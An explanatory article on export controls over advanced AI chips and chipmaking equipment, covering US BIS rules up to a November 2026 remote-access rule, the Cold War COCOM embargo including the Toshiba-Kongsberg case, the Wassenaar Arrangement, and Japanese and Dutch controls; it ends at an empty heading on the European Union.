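# Export controls on advanced AI chips and talent, from COCOM to the 2026 rules

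## What export controls are and why AI chips came under them

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries, users or uses. Governments have long controlled exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to limit China's access to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips. Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have partly supported this effort. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China now restricts foreign travel by its AI specialists.

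The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers American export controls on dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department controls arms exports under separate regulations. BIS does not always write the rules itself. When it announced the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written it.

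The 2018 Act lets BIS impose a control without publishing a draft first. Most of the chip rules have been "interim final rules", which take effect while BIS is gathering comments. Companies dislike this, and one told BIS that the agency had not seemed ready to explain its own October 2022 rule. BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

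### Exports, re-exports and transfers

The legal meaning of "export" is broader than the everyday one. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, any shipment or transmission out of the United States counts, so emailing a design file abroad is an export, just as shipping a crate of processors is. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and BIS calls this a "deemed export". For example, an engineer in Texas who explains a controlled process to a Chinese citizen on a work visa has exported it to China.

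A re-export is the movement of an item from one foreign country to another. A transfer within a country is a change in the item's end user or end use while it stays in the same foreign country. A dealer in Singapore who sends American chips to Shanghai is re-exporting them, while one who sells them to another firm in Singapore is transferring them. If a shipment stops in a third country along the way, BIS still treats it as an export to its final destination.

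The United States claims authority over many goods even when they are outside its borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats nearly everything physically in the United States, and nearly everything of US origin anywhere in the world, as "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. It also includes foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, and some foreign goods that are the product of American technology, software or equipment. The foreign direct product rule, which covers this last group, allows the United States to regulate chips made in a factory in Taiwan. Published software and information are generally not subject to the EAR, and neither are the results of fundamental research. Items that are subject to the EAR do not always need a licence.

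None of these definitions mentions using a chip over a network. A customer in Beijing can use a processor that stays in a Malaysian data centre. The November 2026 rule is an attempt to deal with this, and BIS said it aimed to bring the protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment.

### The questions an exporter has to answer

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five questions that an exporter answers to find out whether a shipment needs a licence. For chips, the outcome depends mostly on four of them.

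To classify an item, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and whether a particular chip belongs there depends on measures of its performance. Exporters may classify their own goods, but misclassifying an item does not remove the need for a licence. Goods that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but have no entry on the list go into a catch-all category, EAR99.

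The controls on an item depend partly on where it is going. Most entries give reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart puts an X by the destinations each reason applies to. For AI chips, the most important country group is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Many of the chip rules also cover Macau.

Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on who will receive it. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. A sale of advanced chips also needs a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer itself operates elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

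Another question on BIS's list is what the recipient will do with the item, because some end uses, such as certain supercomputers, require a licence in their own right. The remaining question is about a party's other conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project.

Controls based on the item and its destination mostly apply to listed goods. Controls on recipients and end uses can apply to anything subject to the EAR, so even an unlisted cable may need a licence if the buyer is restricted.

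Suppose an American company wants to ship a server full of AI chips to Kuala Lumpur. Since 19 November 2026, such a shipment has required a licence because of its destination alone, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS added Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion, the movement of legally exported goods to a forbidden user or country. If the buyer's parent company is in Shenzhen, the 2023 ownership requirement also applies. If the buyer is wholly Malaysian but plans to rent a large amount of capacity to Chinese companies, the new control on remote access applies because of the end use.

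An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS for one if no exception is available. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of approval, some case by case, and some under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them.

### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia, an American company that owns no chip factory, designs most AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts its share of the design market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at over 90 per cent.

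The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the dominant foundry. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. The nanometre figure is a label for the generation of the manufacturing process, and smaller means newer. Foundries print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

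The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have dominated the HBM business. Packaging companies join the memory and processor and test the result. Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers, commonly eight to each. More companies compete at this step than at the earlier ones. The servers go into data centres, where thousands of chips work together as one system. A small number of large cloud companies rent out much of the capacity.

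Export controls on AI chips are workable because a few companies dominate key steps in the supply chain. A government that can set terms for Nvidia, TSMC and ASML does not need to police thousands of manufacturers. But TSMC and ASML are foreign companies, so the United States has needed either the cooperation of other governments or laws that reach beyond its borders. The leverage also lasts only as long as the supply chain stays concentrated. Sastry and colleagues note that market shares could change, and that some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, though considerably less efficiently.

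### Why chips and not ideas

Making an AI system takes data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people. Compute stands out because the performance of general-purpose models improves fairly predictably as developers use more of it in training. Serving a finished model to many users takes a great deal of additional compute.

Chips are also the input to AI that a government can most easily control. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can recall it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. A chip is a physical object, and two customers cannot both use its full capacity at once. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and bandwidth, so a regulator can set numerical limits on which ones may be sold freely. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, partly because they use so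 much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking.

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs on four properties: how easy each is to detect, to withhold from a user and to measure, and how few suppliers it has. They rate compute high on all four, algorithms low on detection and withholding, and skilled people low on measurement. They add that civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to control people. A trained model is also hard to track, because running a copy takes only a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. They see this as a reason to act early, on the inputs to training.

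Their argument has weaknesses, several of which they acknowledge. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Developers may learn to spread training over many sites or use weaker chips, and some specialised military systems need little compute. Controls also give buyers a motive to smuggle chips and build their own supply chain. Most users rent their computing power, and the company that holds the chips decides who may use them, so a control that applies only at the border depends on what that company does after the chips arrive.

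### Purposes and objections

BIS has justified the controls mainly on military grounds. It wrote that the October 2022 rule was meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, and that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The aim of keeping a lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, is less explicit. The 2018 Act treats American leadership in science and technology as a matter of national security. Morrison Foerster go further and read the whole series of rules as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, including civilian ones. The difference between the two aims matters for judging results, because outsiders can compare Chinese and American models but see very little of how the chips help the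 Chinese armed forces.

The main objections concern lost sales, faster Chinese substitution and friction with allies. A member of Congress forwarded to BIS a constituent's warning that the 2022 rule would damage American industry and leave a gap for foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported Chinese analysts' view that demand for cheap AI services could speed the shift to domestic chips. The analysts also expected tighter controls to constrain China's access to advanced computing to some extent. Allies and industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing, before the United States backed away from it in May 2025.

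That retreat left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. The May 2026 guidance responded to this confusion, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). The controls have mostly tightened since 2022, but two of the seven steps below, in May 2025 and January 2026, loosened them.

### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS places controls on exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment.
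- October 2023: BIS rewrites the limits in 3A090 and extends the chip controls to more countries, with effect from 17 November.
- December 2024: BIS issues *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which extends US authority over chipmaking equipment from abroad.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on the weights (the learned numbers) of some closed AI models.
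- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, moves certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS brings in the control on remote access, adds licence requirements for five more countries and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

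## COCOM, the Western embargo on computers from 1949 to 1994

The United States needed other countries' help to control exports long before it restricted AI chips. From 1950 to 1994, it and its allies coordinated an embargo on the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which met in Paris. Computers were among the goods its members argued about most.

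### How the committee worked

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, described how COCOM worked in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). American, British and French officials agreed on the general direction of the embargo, then negotiated in secret with other European governments and finished the framework in November 1949. COCOM began work in January 1950 with seven members, the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined later that year, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined much later, bringing membership to seventeen by the Heritage Foundation's count. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally.

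COCOM had no treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. No government was legally bound to follow a COCOM decision. West German officials told OTA that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because some governments, notably the French, would not acknowledge it in public. Each government enforced the agreed controls through its own law and punished its own companies for violations, and some governments were stricter than others.

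COCOM members kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. They argued mostly over the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers. Members agreed not to sell its most sensitive items without COCOM's permission. They could sell some less sensitive goods in limited quantities, and others if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976.

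All COCOM decisions had to be unanimous. The US National Academies, in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), supported this rule for adding items to the control list but opposed it for removing them. A single government could keep a control in place after the others no longer supported it, and they might then enforce it laxly.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception. Delegates met every week to consider these requests and approved nearly all of them. In 1977 they rejected 31 out of 1,087, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, when computers made up 63 per cent of the total. COCOM's procedures called for a decision within 18 days. The United States missed this deadline more than any other member because so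 many of its departments had to review each case.

American companies also generated about half of the requests, because they led the world in computers. Europeans saw this as hypocritical, and some suspected Washington of holding up rivals' sales to help its own exporters. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of that on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none.

### One sale, from objection to approval

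The British company International Computers Limited (ICL) wanted to sell two of its 1906A computers, worth over £5 million, to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow. ICL had already sold the Soviets four System-4 configurations for nearly $5.7 million, according to *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9* (Holland, 1970).

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer first had to persuade its own government to take the case to COCOM in Paris. The other member governments then examined the computer's specifications, the buyer and the stated use. They often worried that a laboratory would run military calculations on a machine bought for civilian research. The United States objected to the Serpukhov sale, and one objection was enough to block an exception because approval had to be unanimous.

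Edward Heath, the British prime minister, raised the dispute over the two large computers with President Nixon in December 1970. In January a minister told Parliament that talks were continuing, according to Hansard (1971), the official record. On 2 July, after at least half a year of talks, Heath announced that the Americans had withdrawn their objection and that the contract would carry conditions, as Hansard also records.

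A government could also invoke its "national interest" and approve an export despite COCOM's decision, but OTA learned of only about twelve such cases in thirty years. Unilateral refusals caused more trouble. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed himself the following April, but the contract went to a French firm. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions to the general embargo for sales to the Soviet Union.

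### China's changing treatment

During the Korean War the members set up a separate China Committee, whose restrictions on China and North Korea were tighter than those on the Soviet Union. They dropped this "China differential" in 1957, and in 1979 they were still applying the same controls to China and the Soviet Union.

By then several Western governments wanted to trade more with Beijing. West German officials warned OTA that a new differential, this time in China's favour, might break up COCOM, and French officials thought it would discredit the security case for the controls. The members eased the controls for China anyway. In 1985 they approved faster handling of exceptions for sales there, and by 1990 computers up to a performance level called the "China Green Line" were easier to license for China. COCOM survived the disagreement over China because its members still agreed about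 the Soviet Union.

### Machines that outgrew the limits

Through the 1970s and 1980s, officials decided which computers to release for export and which to hold back using the processing data rate (PDR), roughly the millions of bits a computer could process in a second. In the White House memorandum *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, President Nixon raised the ceiling for an "easy access" export procedure from a PDR of 8 to 32.

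COCOM's members then argued for about ten years over which computers to deny the Soviet military. In July 1984 they agreed on a ceiling of 48 for the Soviet bloc, 50 per cent above the old one, according to the Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984). Some of IBM's 4300 mainframes were below it, but the VAX 11/782, a powerful minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), might not be. The allies also accepted a ban on exporting the know-how to make computers, which only the United States had controlled by law. The Defense Department called 48 a "red line", but a Commerce Department official said that COCOM had explicitly rejected one, as *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* reported.

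In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on small computers with a PDR below 2 and little memory, including the Apple II and the Radio Shack TRS-80, according to *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.* (Lachica, 1985). The Apple Macintosh and the IBM PC-AT remained restricted.

Fixed limits soon became a problem with the PC-AT, because manufacturers in many countries built compatible machines and total production passed a million. In the summer of 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced he was easing the controls on personal computers. According to Physics Today, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called in reporters the next day to object. COCOM freed many mass-market products in June 1990. By 1991 a National Academies panel was using PC-AT compatibles as its example of a product that no government could control.

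That panel's *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) proposed a test for such "commodities". A computer would qualify if it met six of eight criteria. These included production of at least a million units, a price under $25,000, a volume under one cubic metre and makers in at least two countries outside COCOM. The panel thought supercomputers could still be controlled because a few companies made them in small numbers, they were hard to move unnoticed, and their owners depended on the maker for service.

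The limits now rose quickly. In May 1990 the White House (1990) proposed freeing computers with a PDR of up to 275, nearly six times the 1984 ceiling, with favourable treatment for civilian buyers up to the China Green Line of 550. The following month COCOM adopted a new measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). CTP covered more kinds of calculation than the older measures of supercomputer speed and, like today's chip thresholds, adjusted for the length of the numbers a machine worked with.

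The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, had a separate arrangement from 1984. At first they controlled about ten of the fastest machines by name. In 1991 they agreed on a threshold of 195 Mtops, and in February 1994 the United States put a new joint figure of 1,500 Mtops into its rules. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), which traces this history, estimated that by mid-1995 governments could no longer effectively control anything below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and projected that this floor would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

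Computers improved faster than COCOM's members could agree on new limits, so ordinary machines kept exceeding the old ones. A Sun workstation cost about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985 and less than $750 in 1990. COCOM reviewed its list on a four-year cycle and needed every member's consent to remove anything. The American threshold for supercomputers was still 100 million calculations a second when the 1991 panel reported that desktop computers would pass that speed within the year. The number of sites to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The panel wanted a threshold that moved with the technology and suggested considering one that covered a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines.

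### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

COCOM's best-known failure involved machine tools. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, arranged to supply the Soviet Union with four machines for milling ships' propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the machines cost $17.4 million, stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes each and could shape propellers 30 feet across. More precisely cut propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to track.

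COCOM's rules barred the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes, and Toshiba Machine's had nine. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told the Norwegian government that they were for the simpler machine. The buyer was a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, the Soviet security service. Once the equipment reached Leningrad, Kongsberg employees restored its full capability, according to the Christian Science Monitor. In a second deal, worth $10.7 million, Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis milling machines as drilling equipment.

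There are two accounts of how the sales were discovered, and both may be true. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki, the small trading company that had brought the parties together, tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then wrote to COCOM. In the other, American defence officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked out what had happened.

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in a CIA journal by an officer who worked on the affair, describes what happened next. The United States presented its first intelligence to Japan in 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. In December 1986 an American under secretary of defence presented fuller evidence, which Japan rejected using information from Toshiba. The Americans announced their findings at a COCOM meeting in January 1987, and Norway began a serious investigation within weeks. Japan admitted the violations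 only after the story reached the American press and Congress took an interest.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Senior executives of both Toshiba companies resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives for supplying parts and software after the original sale of the machines. The time limit for prosecuting that sale had passed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

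In Washington, a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. In 1987, both houses voted for sanctions on the companies. The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions, arguing that working with the allies to strengthen COCOM would be better, but Congress passed a trade bill with sanctions in August 1988 and the president signed it.

How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still disputed. King's College London cites allegations that the sales made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and did between $1 billion and $100 billion of damage to the US Navy, a range too wide to be of much use. Some of the officials who spread the story also stood to gain from it. The CIA officer wrote that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more submarine spending, while others in Washington used them to stoke anger at Japan over trade.

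Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for making submarine parts. Norwegian police findings, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, give this some support. The police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls from 1974 to 1984. Much of the equipment went to military plants, where it helped produce quiet propellers, among other things. Toshiba's eight machines, the first of which were in place by the end of 1983, can therefore account for only part of any improvement, and the public evidence does not show how large a part.

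### What held Soviet computing back

From the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies developed the ES series, a family of computers that copied the design of IBM's System/360. They later copied IBM's System/370 and DEC's PDP-11 and VAX. Copying saved design work and let them use Western software, but it also kept them behind, since engineers could start on a copy only once the original existed. The National Academies' computer panel reported that by 1991 Soviet officials were admitting their factories could no longer make the chips that further copying required.

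Chips were the Russian computer industry's weakest point. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint paper by American and Russian specialists, reported that Russian industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns, which limited each chip to about 30,000 transistors. Western manufacturers were putting well over a million on a chip.

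Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart credit the embargo with much of this. They call the controls on high-performance computers effective "beyond reasonable expectations" and know of few cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using one. The Commerce Department, which administered the controls, paid for their study, but they also told the department that its threshold was out of date.

The Soviets tried to get round the embargo. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over thousands of documents on their effort to collect Western technology, and the CIA published a report on the programme in 1985. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a semiconductor smuggling operation of 1977 to 1980 and the diversion of a VAX computer in 1983, and argues that both directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design.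 Smuggling could equip a design bureau and give engineers machines to take apart, but it could not supply enough computers for a whole economy.

The rival explanation for the Soviet lag is central planning. Goodman, Levin and colleagues name cumbersome political and economic structures, and the weak technology base that went with them, as the two main obstacles. Money does not seem to have been the main problem. According to Time, Moscow put $10 billion into its computer industry between 1970 and 1975, and the industry had about 80 plants and 300,000 workers. Soviet authorities also added to the isolation by forbidding computer designers to use Western components. Cappiello's thesis *Minding the Gap* (2010), a study of the 1960s, concludes that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap.

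Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the embargo from those of Soviet planning failures, because the embargo covered the whole Soviet bloc for as long as it had a computer industry. An earlier embargo on a simpler product, large steel pipe, offers a partial comparison. In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviets pipe for an oil pipeline, but Britain, Italy and Japan refused to go along. The Soviets found other suppliers, expanded their own pipe production and finished the pipeline about a year late. They never caught up in chips that way, even with decades of warning. Most likely, planning failures stopped Soviet industry from closing the gap, and the embargo stopped the government from importing enough chips to make up for it.

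The military effect is harder to judge. Soviet programmers worked hard to get more out of slow machines, and the Russian contributors to the 1994 paper believed this work had been very successful in high-priority applications. The armed forces may have felt the shortage much less than the rest of the country.

### Why COCOM ended

American aid to Western Europe gave the United States the leverage to get COCOM started. In 1949 that aid came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, a US law, provided for cutting off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, though no president ever did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and American leverage was weakening.

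Because that trade was small, the embargo cost little to maintain. The bloc's isolation was itself a barrier to exports and made the Western controls easier to enforce (Jamestown Foundation, 2023). Business executives told OTA in 1979 that even without COCOM, the difficulty of selling to the Soviet Union would have kept exports down. One computer executive, who had an offer to build a machine in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, said the bureaucracy and logistics alone would have put him off.

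COCOM outlasted American aid by decades, which suggests that a shared view of the Soviet threat did more than the aid to hold it together. The National Academies found in 1987 that nobody in the Western alliance seriously challenged the idea that Soviet purchases of advanced technology were a military danger. The allies argued instead over particular goods and procedures.

That agreement ended with the Cold War. In June 1990 the members accepted a British proposal to replace the industrial list with a much shorter "core list", and in May 1991 they agreed to cut the remaining controls by half. After the Soviet Union broke up, they began to treat the countries they had embargoed as possible partners. A British Foreign Office paper, summarised in *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (Nonproarchive, 2023), describes a new forum that offered reforming states easier access to Western goods if they set up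 export controls. The members dissolved COCOM on 31 March 1994, and two years later most of its work passed to a looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia.

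## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the controls of Japan, the Netherlands and the EU

COCOM's seventeen members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, a few months before they closed the old committee. They kept their restrictions in force during the talks and reached agreement in December 1995, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American nuclear security group NTI. The new body is named after the Dutch town where the delegates met. It started in 1996 with 33 countries and now has 42, including Russia but not China.

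Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep a common list of arms and dual-use goods, and the controls on chipmaking equipment in Europe and Japan started from that list. Since 2022 the members have struggled to update it. Japan, the Netherlands and the EU have added controls of their own, and the US Congress now wants to press them to go further.

### How Wassenaar differs from COCOM

Unlike COCOM, Wassenaar has no named target, and its founding document, the *Initial Elements*, states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. Its declared purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, mostly by having members tell each other what they sell and refuse to sell.

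Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government decides on its own licences. Under these rules, Britain could have sold its computers to Serpukhov without waiting for American consent, and would at most have had to notify the other members.

Members report their refusals of ordinary dual-use items in summary twice a year. They report each refusal of an item on a shorter "sensitive" list individually, normally within 30 days and at the latest within 60. If a member approves a sale of a sensitive item that is essentially identical to one another member refused in the previous three years, which diplomats call undercutting, it has to tell the others, again within 30 to 60 days. Because the notice comes after the approval, it cannot stop the sale, though it can embarrass the government that approved it.

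Like COCOM, Wassenaar rests on a political understanding, not a treaty. Members copy the shared entries into their own law, so American and European lists have many codes in common. In both, for example, 4A003 covers computers and 3B001 covers chipmaking equipment.

### The measure for computers

Wassenaar's measure for computers is adjusted peak performance (APP), which replaced COCOM's composite theoretical performance in 2006. An exporter takes each processor in the machine and finds the most floating-point additions and multiplications it can do in a second on numbers at least 64 bits long. The exporter multiplies that rate by a weight and adds up the results:

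APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the rate in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The total is in weighted teraflops (WT). The limit started at 0.75 WT, and members have since raised it to 70.

Numbers of 64 bits suit weapons simulations and weather forecasts, but AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP doesn't count. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips still exceeds the limit, because each chip can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The server scores about 480 WT at the higher weight and 160 at the lower. Nvidia's later B300 is much faster for AI, but Nvidia cut its 64-bit rate to little more than one trillion operations per second, so eight of them score less than 10 WT. A government that relied on APP alone would therefore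 control the older AI server but not the newer one.

### How one member can block an entry

To add an item to the list, a government drafts an entry and experts from all the members review the wording. The entry then goes to the plenary, which usually meets in December. According to Timewell, a Japanese consultancy, the plenary adopts it only if none of the 42 members objects.

Russia has used this power since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes it as a veto that has blocked updates and left members to act separately. The German research institute SWP has written of a "freeze". The export control regimes as a group still agreed on some changes in 2024, and the EU adopted them the following year.

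The other members cannot expel Russia, because a change of membership also needs consensus. An analysis summarised in the trade journal WorldECR (2024) found that Russia values Wassenaar for the international status it brings and for the chance to veto proposals that could harm Russian interests. The Stockholm institute SIPRI recorded that the United States, the EU and their partners used the regimes' lists as the basis for some of their wartime restrictions on Russia. Russia therefore has a say over the wording of lists that other members use against it.

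Wassenaar's members, unlike COCOM's, do not agree on who their adversaries are. Wolf and Weinstein argued in WorldECR for a new body of "techno-democracies" that would work alongside the existing export control regimes, but none has been created yet.

### The workaround

Like-minded governments have instead negotiated entries among themselves and put the same wording into their national lists. This approach is usually nicknamed "Wassenaar minus one" because it leaves out one member, Russia (see *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS). France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists of emerging technologies. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that the lists may differ in language, legal form and coverage, so an exporter with plants in several countries has to check each one.

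In September 2024 BIS placed new US controls on a set of emerging technologies and created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, for countries with equivalent controls. The exception gave other governments a reason to adopt similar controls. An American company selling one of these items looks up the destination in a table. If that country has adopted an equivalent control on the item, the company can generally ship it without applying for a licence.

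CSIS counted eleven countries with similar controls in place or announced, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, none of them AI chips, and not every country qualified for all 24. The list included quantum computers and the refrigeration and electronics they need, several kinds of chipmaking equipment, electron microscopes for imaging chips, and metal 3D printers. It also included the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, the design chipmakers use in their newest processes.

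The arrangement avoids the veto, but countries can join and leave it freely, and none has to refuse a particular sale. CSIS thinks turning it into an actual regime would require strategic alignment among the countries involved.

### Japan

Japan and the Netherlands tightened their rules on chipmaking equipment after talks with the United States in Washington in January 2023. None of the three governments published the terms.

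In March 2023 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, effective 23 July. Eleven are machines that deposit thin films on a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes chips. Four types are for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The list goes well beyond lithography because Japanese companies are strong across the whole process. Tokyo Electron, for instance, makes deposition and etching machines, and Nikon and Canon make lithography machines.

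The rule requires a licence for every destination and does not mention China. METI offered simplified bulk licences for 42 countries and regions, but China is not one of them, so a Japanese company that wants to sell a listed machine to Shanghai has to apply for that sale individually.

METI added more items in September 2024, including quantum computers, chips that work at very low temperatures, electron microscopes for imaging chips and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. These additions overlapped with the American list of the same month because the like-minded states had agreed on the shared entries. METI added more items in 2025.

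### The Netherlands

Two rules cover ASML's lithography machines. One comes from Wassenaar and the other is Dutch.

The Wassenaar list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, so ASML has always needed a Dutch licence to export them. Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government let a licence for a Chinese customer lapse in 2019 and has not renewed it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

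The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres. For these the list has a second test, the smallest feature the machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. ASML's best DUV machines reach 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. The formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres. The list controls machines that reach 45 nanometres or less, so immersion machines fell just outside it. But factories can print much finer patterns with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, and Chinese foundries have done so.

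The Dutch government closed this gap with a national regulation that took effect on 1 September 2023. One of its tests is how precisely a machine lines up each layer of a chip with the one before, with a limit of 1.5 nanometres. In practice the regulation covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for shipping two of these models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, to a few customers in China.

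In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to two older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States had claimed authority over some sales of these machines in October 2023 because they contain American parts. After the change, ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for its licences. In April 2025 the Dutch government added certain measuring and inspection equipment.

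Dutch officials consider each licence application individually, so a licence requirement is not a ban. They have never published a presumption of denial for DUV machines. The Netherlands has stopped all EUV sales to China but allowed some DUV sales, and the current dispute is mostly about DUV machines.

### The European Union

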